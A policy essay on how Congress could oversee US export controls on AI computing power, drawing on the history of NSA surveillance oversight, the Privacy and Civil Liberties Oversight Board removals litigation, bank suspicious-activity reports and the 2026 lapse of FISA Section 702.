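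Alarms also come from outside the industry. *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) recounts that Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud, and that this came to light only when Reuters journalists read Chinese procurement documents. The essay, by a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, uses the case to argue for compulsory reporting.

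The export law gives the two committees more power over confidential information than the intelligence committees have over secrets. The section that keeps license data from the public also requires Commerce to give a committee with jurisdiction any license application or report the department has obtained, if either the chair or the senior minority member asks. The committee can publish confidential information if its full membership determines that withholding it would be against the national interest. The president has no formal right to object, and the committee does not need the whole chamber's permission.

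The House committee used this power in October 2021, when it released figures on licenses BIS had approved between November 2020 and April 2021. BIS had approved 113 licenses worth $61 billion for suppliers of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and 188 worth nearly $42 billion for suppliers of SMIC, China's largest chip maker. Commerce complained that a snapshot of approvals was misleading, since companies leave many of their licenses unused. The complaint was fair, and Commerce could make it openly because the committee had published the figures.

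Before 2025 the committees mostly had to ask for export licensing data. Under the *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025), Commerce must send them a yearly report, with the first due by August 19, 2026. For each application, the report must list the applicant, the item, the end user and its location, the estimated value, the decision and the date. It must also cover Commerce's end-use checks, which are inspections of how buyers use what they bought. Only the aggregate statistics are exempt from the confidentiality rule, and Commerce must leave out anything that might jeopardize an investigation. The committees could already have requested all of this, as Akin's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* points out, but now they don't have to know what to ask for.

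But Congress wrote the act before BIS regulated remote access, and the act covers only exports to companies that are both in an arms-embargoed country and on one of two BIS lists of restricted companies. A data center in Johor meets neither condition. If an American manufacturer applies for a license to send it 1,000 chips for an unlisted company from Shenzhen, the application does not have to appear in the report or the totals.

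| Information about compute customers | In the yearly report under the 2025 act | Available if a committee asks |
|---|---|---|
| License application for chips going to a listed company in China | Yes | Yes |
| License application for a Malaysian data center serving an unlisted Chinese company | No | Yes |
| Monthly report on chips for US-headquartered companies in the five named countries | No | Yes |
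| BIS letter requiring one supplier to get a license | No | Unclear, because BIS wrote the letter and did not obtain it from anyone |
| Ownership records that a supplier keeps | No | Only if BIS has collected them; otherwise the committee needs a subpoena |

The committees may also struggle to learn why BIS acted. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council shaped the November rule, and presidents of both parties have resisted letting council staff testify. If BIS suspects a data center because of an intercepted message, the Banking Committee will usually have to rely on the intelligence committees, which handle such material routinely but know less about chips.

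### Who should be told, how often, and what they may publish

Congress could start by amending the 2025 act to cover the items the table shows as missing. BIS would then report every license application under the remote-access rule, the number of demands for customer records, the letters it sent to individual suppliers and any new interpretation of the rule. Yearly reports are enough for the details, but BIS should report totals every quarter. It should report any serious misuse of files or new interpretation within seven days, because a committee that learns of it a year later can do little about it.

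Both committees should receive the reports in full, and each member should be able to name one cleared aide to read them too. Rockefeller struggled partly because he had nobody to ask. The intelligence committees should receive any classified basis for a decision, and BIS should tell the Banking and Foreign Affairs committees that such material exists, so that they know to ask about it. If an emergency requires briefing only the leaders, both full committees should receive the same briefing within 30 days.

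Members outside the committees need less information, but they need it before they vote. BIS should write to all of them directly, at least 30 days before any vote on renewing the reporting power, so that no chair can hold the letter back. Most of what they need isn't secret, so the letter could be unclassified and members could read it without visiting a secure room. It could describe the kinds of records BIS holds, how many customers they cover, how often officials open them and what the auditor found. A future Congress could waive the 30 days, but it would have to do so openly.

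The auditor, rather than BIS, should write the part of the briefing paper on violations. The Justice Department wrote the 2009 paper to support a power it wanted to keep, and so it described the violations mildly. *Closing the Remote Access Loop* answers worries about surveillance by pointing out that reporting would not reveal cloud users' private content. The Justice Department gave members the same assurance about phone calls in 2009, and it was true, but such a general assurance would tell members little. They would learn more from reading one complete customer file with the names removed.

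The committees should keep their existing power to publish by a vote of the full membership, but give BIS a few days' notice so that it can point out a trade secret or an open investigation. A majority can abuse this power. In January 2018 the House Intelligence Committee voted for the first time to publish classified information, using a House rule that gives the president five days to object. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the Republican majority released its own memo criticizing the FBI's surveillance of Carter Page and voted against releasing the Democrats' reply, which did not come out until weeks later. A compute law should require any such release to include the minority's views.

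A committee member who stands nearly alone, as Wyden did in 2013, needs a way to correct false testimony that doesn't depend on winning a vote. If an official gives a false answer about compute reporting in a public hearing, any member of the committee should be able to ask the agency in writing for a correction. The agency would have ten days to correct the record or defend its answer to the auditor. If the auditor found the answer false, the committee would have to mark that part of the transcript as unreliable. Such a mark would have revealed a great deal about a program as secret as the NSA's, but the compute controls are already public.

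## Keep an outside watchdog working when a president opposes it

The safeguards for compute reporting all need someone who will contradict the agency in writing, and a president who supports the agency may want that person removed. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) has faced this problem since Congress created it. White House staff rewrote one of its reports, and presidents have stopped it from functioning by leaving its seats empty and by dismissing its members.

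### From the White House to an independent agency

The 9/11 Commission recommended such a board in July 2004, arguing that the government's growing powers needed stronger checks. Congress created it that year but placed it inside the Executive Office of the President. Its members served "at the pleasure of the President" and under his general supervision, and he could appoint three of the five without Senate confirmation.

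The arrangement broke down over the board's first annual report to Congress. White House staff made more than 200 revisions to the report, according to a *Washington Post* article cited in a 2025 federal district court decision, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. They deleted a passage on antiterrorism programs that intelligence officials had considered potentially problematic. Board member Lanny Davis resigned over the edits and told Congress in July 2007 that independent oversight was impossible while the White House treated members as its own staff.

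The next month Congress moved the board out of the White House. It required the Senate to confirm all five members, gave them six-year terms, and deleted the phrases about serving at the president's pleasure and under the president's supervision. But it did not require a president to have a stated cause for dismissing a member. It also declined, for the second time, to let the board issue its own subpoenas.

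The new board barely functioned until August 2012. The Senate did not confirm President Bush's nominees, and President Obama named nobody until the end of 2010. FISA court judges kept renewing the phone-records orders in those years, when a working board could have examined the program. The board again lacked a working majority from early 2017 until October 2018, because members left and nobody replaced them.

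### What the board found out

After the Snowden disclosures, a bipartisan group of senators asked the board to examine the NSA's programs. In January 2014 the board concluded by three votes to two that Section 215 did not authorize the bulk collection of phone records. The majority also doubted the program's usefulness and recommended ending it. That July the board found the core of the Section 702 program lawful, so it was not simply hostile to surveillance. David Medine, then the board's chairman, counted more than 100 facts that the government declassified so that the board could publish its findings.

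The board's less famous work is better evidence of what an inside watchdog can see. The board reviewed programs run under Executive Order 12333, the president's general rules for intelligence collection, which cover much of the surveillance abroad that the FISA court does not oversee. These included a bulk collection program at the CIA. Senators Martin Heinrich and Ron Wyden wrote in a 2021 letter that even the Senate Intelligence Committee had not known the program's nature and full extent until the board reported on it. Their letter appears in the Brennan Center for Justice's *Brief of Members of Congress as Amici Curiae* (2025), which eleven Democratic legislators, including both senators, filed in support of the board members whom President Trump dismissed.

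The board's staff had also recommended that CIA analysts write down a reason whenever they searched for information about an American. The CIA declassified the recommendation in February 2022. At a public hearing the next month, Wyden asked the agency's director, William Burns, to adopt it. Burns promised to do so within six months and testified a year later that the agency had done so. The board could not have ordered this change, but its staff's recommendation gave a senator something specific to ask for in public.

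In September 2023 the board published a second report on Section 702 with 26 recommendations, 19 from the majority and seven from two dissenting members. The eleven legislators' table lists ten of them, or 38 percent, as part of Congress's 2024 law, although the legislators claim that Congress included almost half. Congress adopted some of the ten only in part. One of the ten was the 180-day limit on reviewing FISA court opinions for release. Congress did not adopt the majority's main proposal, that the FISA court approve searches for Americans, and a similar warrant requirement failed in the House on a 212–212 tie.

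The law included four of the dissenters' seven recommendations but only six of the majority's 19. Legislators who distrusted the majority could still use the board's work because it included a competing view from members who had read the same secret files. An oversight body with a single head has no dissenting members to offer such a view.

### What stops without a quorum

The board needs three members for most official action. With fewer, it cannot issue advice or reports in its own name, ask the attorney general for a subpoena, or open a new project, even at Congress's request. Its staff may finish projects that the full board began but may not widen them, even if they discover something new. Any remaining member can also block a staff report.

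Government lawyers have argued that the board keeps significant authority in this condition. They have a point, since the staff published the 2026 report on Section 702 and included recent figures for the FBI's searches, but a single member could have blocked the report.

The board also depends on the agencies it reviews. If an official refuses to hand over records, the board can only complain to the head of that official's agency. The attorney general can turn down its requests to subpoena a private company, but must explain why and notify the Judiciary committees. In late 2015, Congress also barred the board from information about covert action.

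### The January 2025 removals in court

On January 21, 2025, a White House personnel official emailed the board's three Democratic members and told them to resign within two days or lose their positions. He gave no reason. None resigned, and the White House dismissed them, leaving Beth Williams, a Republican, as the only member. Removing two of the four would have been enough to end the quorum.

Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. Trump had nominated both in his first term. Before their dismissal, they were preparing a report on Section 702 for Congress to use when the provision came up for renewal in April 2026.

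The case went to Judge Reggie Walton, who in 2009 had taken away the NSA's free access to the phone records while serving on the FISA court. He had to decide whether Congress had protected the members from dismissal and, if so, whether the Constitution allowed it. He found no explicit protection in the statute, and earlier courts had held that a fixed term sets a maximum but doesn't guarantee that a member will serve all of it. But judges can also infer protection from a body's design and function. Walton reasoned that a bipartisan expert board that often has to criticize the executive could not do its job if the president could dismiss members for their criticism.

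On the constitutional question, Walton relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision that let Congress protect members of certain expert commissions from being fired at will by the president. The Court had later limited that protection to bodies without substantial executive power. Walton found that the board had little or none, since it makes no rules, decides no disputes and cannot punish anyone. In May 2025 he ordered the board to treat both men as members.

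The government has a strong argument from the wording of the statute. Congress knows how to write a removal protection, and it rewrote this statute in 2007 without including one. In an appeal brief described in MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025), the Justice Department called it implausible that the rewrite had created such a protection. Walton answered that Congress had also deleted the words that let members serve at the president's pleasure, which would be odd if it wanted nothing to change.

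On July 1, 2025, the federal appeals court in Washington suspended Walton's order, which had lasted less than six weeks. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, the judges thought the government would probably win because the statute did not clearly limit the president's power. They also held that forcing a president to work with officials he had removed would interfere with his power to supervise the executive branch. That October, the court put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission.

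### What *Slaughter* decided

Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed removal only for causes such as neglect of duty. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Trump and overturned *Humphrey's Executor*. The Court reasoned that Congress cannot protect officers from dismissal if their agencies have "significant executive power", according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Won't Hear Challenge to NLRB Member Removal* (2026).

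The argument for letting the president dismiss commissioners starts from the Constitution, which gives executive power to one elected person and makes that person responsible for carrying out the laws. If a commissioner can sue companies and the president cannot dismiss the commissioner, voters who dislike the lawsuits have nobody to vote out. Protected officials may also keep pursuing the policies of a president whom voters have replaced.

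Supporters of protection from removal answer that Congress creates these agencies and may decide that some of their work needs judgment free of political pressure. The Supreme Court wrote in 1935 that someone who holds office at another's pleasure cannot be relied on to act independently against that person's will. This argument is especially strong for a watchdog, whose job is to criticize. The accountability argument is weaker for a watchdog, because a president who disagrees with the PCLOB can ignore its advice without dismissing anyone. But the board also reads some of the executive branch's most secret files, and a president could reasonably object to opening them to people he distrusts.

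Judges have since applied *Slaughter* widely. In October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case of a dismissed member of the National Labor Relations Board. Later that month Judge Dabney Friedrich ruled against a dismissed member of the National Transportation Safety Board. RedState's *Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects Racial Discrimination Claim* (2026) reports that she accepted that Trump had broken the statute but found its protection against dismissal unconstitutional. She pointed to the safety board's executive work, which includes investigating, helping law enforcement and issuing binding regulations. The PCLOB investigates but issues no regulations, so her ruling doesn't settle its case. The Supreme Court has kept at least one limit on dismissals. The New Republic's *Supreme Court Gives Trump More Power Over Independent Agencies* notes that it stopped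 Trump from dismissing Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve.

A panel of the appeals court heard the PCLOB case on November 17, 2026. The members' lawyer argued that the 2007 changes showed that Congress wanted the board to be independent of the president (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). The panel does not appear to have ruled by the end of November. LeBlanc and Felten have to win on both the statute and the Constitution, so the panel could rule for the government without applying *Slaughter* by holding that the statute does not protect members from removal.

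Even a victory would probably not restore the quorum, because only LeBlanc, whose term runs to January 2028, could return. Felten could have stayed until January 29, 2026, at the latest. LeBlanc and Williams would make two members, which is too few. Trump had nominated nobody for the empty seats by September 2025, and the staff issued the 2026 report on Section 702, which suggests that the board still had no quorum then. It is unclear who sits on the board now.

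### Where to put a compute watchdog

For compute, a body that the president cannot easily dismiss, or one that keeps reporting after a dismissal, is safer than a copy of the PCLOB, even if Congress explicitly protected the copy's members against dismissal. If the new board only gave advice, judges might decide that *Slaughter* did not apply. But a president could dismiss the members anyway, and the PCLOB case was still undecided nearly two years after the removals.

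#### An auditor inside Congress

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress and already reviews export licensing. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term. A congressional commission recommends candidates, and the president makes the appointment with the Senate's consent. Only Congress can remove the comptroller general, by impeachment or by a joint resolution for causes such as neglect of duty.

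Congress's control also limits what the office may do. In 1986 the Supreme Court struck down part of a budget law that let the comptroller general dictate spending cuts, ruling that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. The GAO could therefore audit BIS's demands for customer files but could not approve or block them.

Congress can also cut the GAO's budget. In 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting it by nearly half, though Congress did not adopt the cut. The GAO's limited access to records is the bigger weakness. It can sue an agency that withholds them, but in 2002 a federal judge dismissed its suit for the records of Vice President Cheney's energy task force, and intelligence agencies have often resisted its audits.

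#### Inspectors general

The Commerce Department's inspector general could start auditing soonest, but the president can dismiss inspectors general at will after giving Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons. Trump dismissed about 17 of them without notice the same week he dismissed the PCLOB members. In September 2025 a federal judge found the inspector general dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone, because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again.

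An inspector general's office needs no quorum, and a deputy can take over when the head leaves. But the deputy may be more cautious after seeing what happened to the head.

#### Court-appointed reviewers

Judges could appoint the cleared lawyers and technical experts who examine BIS's demands, and only judges could dismiss them. The president must send the judiciary's budget request to Congress unchanged. A judge who does not get the records can refuse to approve BIS's next demand, which is a stronger response than issuing a report.

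But judges can examine only the issues raised in the cases before them. In 2003 the appeals court in Washington removed a monitor whom a trial judge had appointed, over the government's objection, to investigate the Interior Department's management of Native American trust accounts. It held that the judge had no authority to give a monitor such a wide investigative role. Congress would therefore have to define a reviewer's job by statute and tie it closely to the approval of demands. The reviewer would then probably never see a file that BIS opened for no stated purpose.

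#### States and allied countries

An American president cannot dismiss a Dutch or Malaysian regulator. Many of the data centers under the November rule are abroad, so a regulator there could enter the building and ask which customer records the operator had sent to its American supplier. The regulator could not open BIS's files, might not want to annoy a government whose chips its country needs, and might keep the customer lists for its own use. An American state could question companies on its own territory, but the Justice Department would probably argue that federal export law overrides the state's rules.

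Foreign governments can also pressure Washington. In 2023 the European Commission approved transfers of Europeans' personal data to participating American companies, relying partly on the PCLOB's oversight of surveillance. A French legislator challenged the approval and lost in September 2025, but the judges assessed the arrangement as it stood in 2023, before the removals. If European officials withdrew the approval because the board no longer worked, many American companies would have a reason to ask the president to restore the board.

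#### A private auditor

Congress could instead require chip suppliers and large data centers to hire an outside auditor and publish the results. The auditor could compare what companies sent to BIS with what customers were told, without needing BIS's cooperation.

Whoever hires an auditor can usually replace it. If BIS hired the auditor, it could end the contract. If the companies hired the auditor, they might choose a lenient firm. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for other work, and Andersen approved accounts that turned out the following year to be badly misleading. The GAO could reduce this risk by assigning auditors to companies, with the companies paying a fixed fee. Even then, the auditor would see how companies reported their customers but not what officials did with the reports.

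| Design | Who can remove it | Who can starve it of money or data | Can it report without a quorum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board like the PCLOB | The president, at least while the court case is open | Congress controls the money; agencies can delay records | No, apart from staff reports that one member can block |
| GAO | Congress, for stated causes | Congress controls the money; BIS can resist giving records | Yes |
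| Inspector general | The president, after notice to Congress | Congress and the administration control the money; officials can delay records | Yes |
| Court-appointed reviewer | The judges | Congress controls the money; BIS controls which cases arise | Yes, if the judge allows publication |
| State or foreign regulator | Its own government | Its own government controls the money; BIS can refuse its files | Depends on local law |
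| Private auditor | Whoever hires it | Whoever pays it; BIS can refuse its files | Yes |

### Making a dismissal less useful

The GAO should be the main watchdog. Its head is the hardest for a president to remove, and it can audit without the powers that the Supreme Court denied it. Commerce's inspector general could continue with routine checks, and court-appointed reviewers could examine the demands that need a judge's approval. If the president dismissed the inspector general, the other two could continue their work.

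BIS should send the second copy of its access log directly to the GAO every day, so that the GAO does not have to ask for records and wait, as the PCLOB does. With an automatic feed, a missing day would be obvious immediately, and the GAO would already have everything up to that point. Congress should also fund the compute audit for several years at a time, so that opponents could not end it by cutting the money from one annual budget.

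The statute should set the dates of the reports so that no vote is needed to open a project. Before each report, BIS would have 30 days to mark trade secrets and intelligence sources. If it did not answer, the GAO would publish the findings and totals without naming any customer. Congress would have to write this into law as an exception to the confidentiality rule for export records.

If Congress still preferred a board because its members can dissent, it could avoid the PCLOB's weakest rules. Any single member should be able to publish findings, and no member should be able to block a staff report. Members should stay until their successors arrive, while PCLOB members can stay only one year after their terms end. That change would stop a president from emptying the board by failing to nominate replacements, but not from firing its members.

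Congress could also bar BIS from making new bulk demands for customer files, its strongest power, whenever the watchdog has gone 90 days without a permanent or acting head or has stopped receiving the log. The bar would lift once the problem was fixed. This would give a president who wanted the files a reason to keep the watchdog working.

The condition would let a president who disliked the compute controls weaken them by dismissing the watchdog, and senators could do the same by refusing to confirm a new one. It should therefore cover only bulk demands. Licensing and demands for a named customer's file would continue, so a front company could not benefit from the vacancy. Judges would probably also accept the condition more readily than a limit on dismissals, because the president could still remove anyone he was entitled to remove and would lose only a power that Congress had chosen to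 give BIS.

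## Measure whether the reports are useful and let the power expire

A watchdog could confirm that BIS officials had a proper reason for opening every customer file without knowing whether the files had helped them catch anyone. Overseers of American surveillance mostly checked whether the agencies obeyed the rules, and few asked whether the programs worked. The agencies had little reason to raise that question themselves.

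### Why secret programs rarely face a test

If a city installs speed cameras, it can compare accidents before and after, and drivers who resent the cameras can dispute the figures. Outsiders can't check an intelligence program this way, because the agency keeps its failures and successes secret. Only the people who run the program know how often it found nothing, and they help choose which successes to declassify. They also have a reason to keep a useless program, because they will face an inquiry if they end it shortly before an attack but not if they keep it.

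The judges were poorly placed to fill the gap, because their job was to apply the statute and they generally accepted the government's view of what security required. But in the March 2009 order that restricted the NSA's searches of phone records, Judge Walton wrote that it was time for the government to explain how the program's value justified collecting so much information about Americans. The government answered with statements from the heads of the NSA and the FBI, and the court kept renewing the program until 2015.

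*Connecting the Dots* (Erwin, 2014) pointed out that the program's value also mattered to its legality. Judge Eagan had accepted that every call record was relevant because analysts needed them all to find terrorists. That argument is much weaker if the analysts rarely found any terrorists.

### The claim of more than 50 disrupted plots

On June 18, 2013, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told the House Intelligence Committee that the phone-records program and Section 702 had together helped prevent more than 50 potential terrorist events around the world. The official list had 54 cases. Defenders of both programs repeated the number for months.

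The number combined two very different programs and counted any case to which either had contributed. In October Alexander agreed, under questioning by Senator Leahy, that not all 54 cases were plots and that only 13 had some connection to the United States. He also agreed that the phone records had been essential in only one or two cases.

The government's best example was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver. The NSA linked his phone to a number it associated with al-Shabaab, a militant group in Somalia, and in 2013 a jury convicted him of sending the group about $8,500. He had not planned an attack. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 2020, but after reading the classified record, the judges wrote that it did not match the impression officials had given of the program's importance to the case.

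The PCLOB had meanwhile reviewed the government's evidence, including the 12 cases on the list that involved phone records. In January 2014 it reported that it had "not identified a single instance" of a threat to the United States in which the program made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation (quoted in beSpacific's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Issues Report*). A group of experts whom President Obama had asked to review the programs had concluded in December 2013 that the phone records were "not essential to preventing attacks" (quoted by the Cato Institute).

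Rachel Brand, one of the board's two dissenting members, objected that a program's value can't depend only on whether it has already stopped an unknown plot, because the records might matter in a future emergency and sometimes helped agents decide which leads to follow first. The objection would be persuasive for a program that had run for six months, but after more than seven years it would justify keeping almost anything, since nobody can prove that a set of records will never help. The agencies also had every reason to show the board their best cases.

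### The successor program and Section 702

The program that replaced bulk collection let the NSA obtain the records of a suspect's phone number and of the numbers in contact with it. According to a 2020 PCLOB report, the NSA still received 151 million records in 2016, 534 million in 2017 and 434 million in 2018, counting duplicates. The 2018 records covered more than 19 million phone numbers, although the NSA had only 11 targets that year.

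The program cost over $100 million in three years, according to a separate statement in the PCLOB report. According to another passage, the program produced 15 intelligence reports, most of which the FBI found redundant. Only two gave the bureau information it didn't already have. That comes to nearly $7 million for each intelligence report and over $50 million for each one with new information.

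The phone companies also kept sending records that the NSA had no right to receive. In June 2018 the agency announced that it was deleting everything it had collected under the program since 2015, because it could not separate the lawful records from the others. It shut the program down early the next year. *Statement of Chairman Adam Klein* draws lessons for future surveillance from the program's short life. One is that an agency can judge a program's value when the costs are large and the errors keep recurring. Another is that it may want to keep the power anyway. In August 2019 the director of national intelligence told Congress that the NSA had suspended the program, but still asked lawmakers to make the authority permanent.

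In July 2014 the same board found that Section 702 had helped the government discover plots and understand how terrorist groups worked. In about 30 of the cases the board reviewed, information from Section 702 had first alerted the government to unknown terrorists or plots, and in about 20 more it had supported an existing investigation. The finding is credible because the board had rejected the phone program six months earlier for not working.

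More recent claims about Section 702 are harder to weigh. Michigan Public (2026) repeats the government's statement that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the program. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) quotes the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, as warning that losing the program would "degrade our worldwide combat lethality". Both may well be right. But the percentage measures how often analysts used the information, without showing how often they could have learned the same thing another way. The board's count of 30 cases comes closer to showing that.

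Section 702 surveillance usually began with a particular foreigner whom the government already had reason to suspect, while the bulk phone program began with everyone. Compute reporting falls somewhere between them. License applications cover only a narrow group, customers with a parent in a restricted country and a contract above the threshold, but a bulk demand for customer files would be much more like the phone program. Congress should therefore require stronger evidence that bulk demands help before letting them continue.

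### What banks' reports produce

Banks' reports of suspicious activity are the closest parallel to compute reports and have a much longer record. A bank must generally file one within 30 days of noticing a transaction of at least $5,000 that may involve a crime. Banks and other financial companies filed about 4.6 million in fiscal year 2023, or more than 12,000 a day, and the yearly number has more than doubled since 2014. They also filed over 20 million reports of cash transactions above $10,000, which are required even when nothing seems suspicious.

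A bank employee who deliberately tells a customer about a suspicious-activity report can go to prison for up to five years. The ban keeps money launderers from moving their funds, but it also means that a customer who could expose a false report by explaining the transaction never gets the chance. The law protects banks from lawsuits over what they report, while regulators can fine them heavily for missing something, so a bank that is unsure has good reason to file.

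In a 2020 GAO survey, over 72 percent of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies said they had used bank reports in their investigations between 2015 and 2018. A later GAO review found that law enforcement had looked at only about 5 percent of the cash reports filed from 2014 through 2023. In 2022, 26 years after banks began filing suspicious-activity reports, the GAO told the Justice Department to improve its statistics on how agencies use bank reports. Congress had ordered those statistics the year before.

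The most favorable figure comes from criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service. In more than 80 percent of the cases they sent for prosecution in recent years, a bank had filed a report related to the main suspect. But with about 25 million reports filed a year, many suspects would have one on file whether or not it helped the investigation. In a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4 percent of the suspicious-activity reports that member banks filed. The institute wants lighter rules, and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank, so the share they use is probably higher.

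Nobody can work out from these figures how many crimes the reports stopped. The government would have needed to record, as each case closed, whether a report had started it, added something new or repeated what agents already knew. Keeping such records takes little work if it is done from the beginning, but reconstructing them for 4.6 million old reports is almost impossible.

### Nine true reports and 500 false ones

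A compute reporting scheme could produce mostly false reports even if the providers' checks are good. Suppose cloud providers have 10,000 large customers, ten of whom secretly pass computing power to restricted companies. If the checks catch 90 percent of those ten and wrongly flag 5 percent of everyone else, they will flag nine diverters and about 500 innocent customers.

BIS would then receive about 509 reports, of which fewer than 2 percent would be correct. The test classifies about 95 percent of customers correctly, but innocent customers outnumber diverters by almost a thousand to one, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false reports than true ones. Overall accuracy is a useless measure here, because a provider that never flagged anybody would be right about 99.9 percent of its customers and would catch no diverters.

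| Situation, with 10,000 customers | True reports | False reports | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 diverters, 5 percent wrongly flagged | 9 | 500 | 2 percent |
| 100 diverters, 5 percent wrongly flagged | 90 | 495 | 15 percent |
| 10 diverters, 0.5 percent wrongly flagged | 9 | 50 | 15 percent |
| 10 diverters, with a second independent check as good as the first | 8 | 25 | 24 percent |

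A second check removes most of the false reports, but only if it isn't prone to the same mistakes as the first. If a customer is flagged for sharing a name with a Chinese shareholder, searching the same ownership database again will repeat the error, but a reviewer who asks for the customer's passport will avoid it.

The harm from 500 false reports depends on what happens to the customers. If a BIS analyst spends eight hours on each report, the reviews take about 4,000 hours, or two people for a year, and catching nine guilty companies would justify that work. If the data centers cancel the contracts of everyone they report, 500 innocent companies lose their computing power along with the nine guilty ones.

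The 5 percent is easy to measure, because a reviewer can count how many reports turn out to be wrong. The 90 percent is much harder, because nobody knows about the diverters who got through. Checking a sample of unflagged customers would hardly help when only one in 9,500 is a diverter. A better method is to have investigators pose as front companies and try to rent chips from, for example, 20 data centers. GAO investigators did something similar in 2007, when they set up a sham company and obtained a license for radioactive materials from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within 28 days. If 18 of the 20 data centers caught the investigators, the true detection rate would probably be between 68 and 99 percent, a rough estimate but far better than an assumption.

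### How Section 702 expired without stopping

An agency rarely volunteers the evidence that would end its program, so Congress gave Section 702 an expiry date, known as a sunset. Officials who want to keep the power must then justify it to Congress. The 2024 renewal was due to expire on April 20, 2026, but Congress moved the date to June 12 through two short extensions.

On April 29 the House voted 235 to 191 to renew the section until April 2029, according to Banner and Backbone. The bill added monthly reviews of the FBI's searches for Americans and criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the search rules, but left approval of the searches to the FBI's own lawyers. It also barred the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency. On June 5 the Senate refused to take up the bill, by 47 votes to 52. Roll Call's *FISA reauthorization stalls in early-morning Senate vote* (2026) attributes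 the Republican defections to members' desire for changes to the program.

Six days later the House rejected a three-week extension by 198 to 218. Locke Step, in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, explains that Democrats refused any extension while Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, was President Trump's acting director of national intelligence. Nineteen Republicans voted no because the bill had no warrant requirement. A major surveillance law therefore expired partly because of an appointment, and hardly anyone on either side had argued that the program didn't work.

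The repeal of Section 702 had very little immediate effect. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the repeal was automatic but left existing orders in force. The FISA court had approved the latest certification about a month before the law was first due to lapse, so collection can continue until March 17, 2027. The court had already held in Yahoo's case in 2008 that a directive outlived the temporary law behind it. Congress has since strengthened the wording that keeps such orders in force, according to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026).

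The arrangement has a sensible purpose, because an abrupt stop could interrupt surveillance of someone planning an attack. But it let the government continue for nine months as if Congress had renewed the law. After that, the change could be drastic, because without Section 702 the government would generally need a separate court order for each target. The program had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), and the FISA court approved only 250 final applications for individual electronic surveillance that year.

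On June 6, according to the Congressional Research Service, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Intelligence and Judiciary committees, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio. They asked him to have the agencies identify other ways of collecting the same intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to cover the gap.

### The push to renew inside the defense bill

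The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. The attorney general, the director of national intelligence and the head of the CIA then asked leaders of the outgoing Congress for a renewal by December 9. Representative Jim Himes, the Connecticut Democrat who will chair the House Intelligence Committee, told Republicans to "take the win that's on the table", according to Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?*. He expected the next Congress to pass a very different version.

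Supporters of renewing the surveillance law settled on attaching it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill, which Congress has passed every year since 1961. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said the Senate didn't have two weeks to spend on the surveillance law alone. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that supporters wanted to use the defense bill even though the new majority would probably reform the program. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, thought the renewal could pass in 2026 only as part of a larger bill. On November 12, more than two dozen groups urged congressional leaders to keep it out of any must-pass bill and called for a warrant requirement (Common Dreams, *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*). *Establishment Dems Want to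 Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Senator Wyden also opposed a renewal without major reforms.

In early December, lawmakers feared that the defense bill would fail for the first time in decades because of divisions over the war with Iran and spending of more than $1 trillion, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026). On December 3 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, began the procedure for a package to keep the government open after December 11. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reports that he hoped to add the defense bill and a farm bill to it. Negotiators had not published the text, and it was still unclear whether it would renew Section 702.

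Supporters of the plan can argue that the country is at war, that members have debated Section 702 for years and that a larger bill has often been the only way to finish anything in December. But a member who wants both a defense budget and a warrant requirement would have to vote yes or no on the whole package. The expiry date would force Congress to decide without giving members a separate vote on the program.

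### Set the measures before the first report

For compute, Congress should state in the law what the reports are for. If their purpose is to keep restricted companies from renting large amounts of advanced computing power, the main measure should be how many such customers BIS first learned about from a report. An analyst would have to record what BIS knew before opening the report, which takes a minute and prevents the agency from later crediting the report with a case that began with a tip.

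BIS should publish yearly figures on the reports it received, the reports that someone opened, the customers it cleared, the restricted customers it confirmed, and the actions it took, such as refusing a license or ending a customer's access. The access log already records who opened each file, so the GAO could check the figures without asking BIS for a recount. Section 702's yearly statistics include the number of targets, but that number doesn't show what the surveillance achieved.

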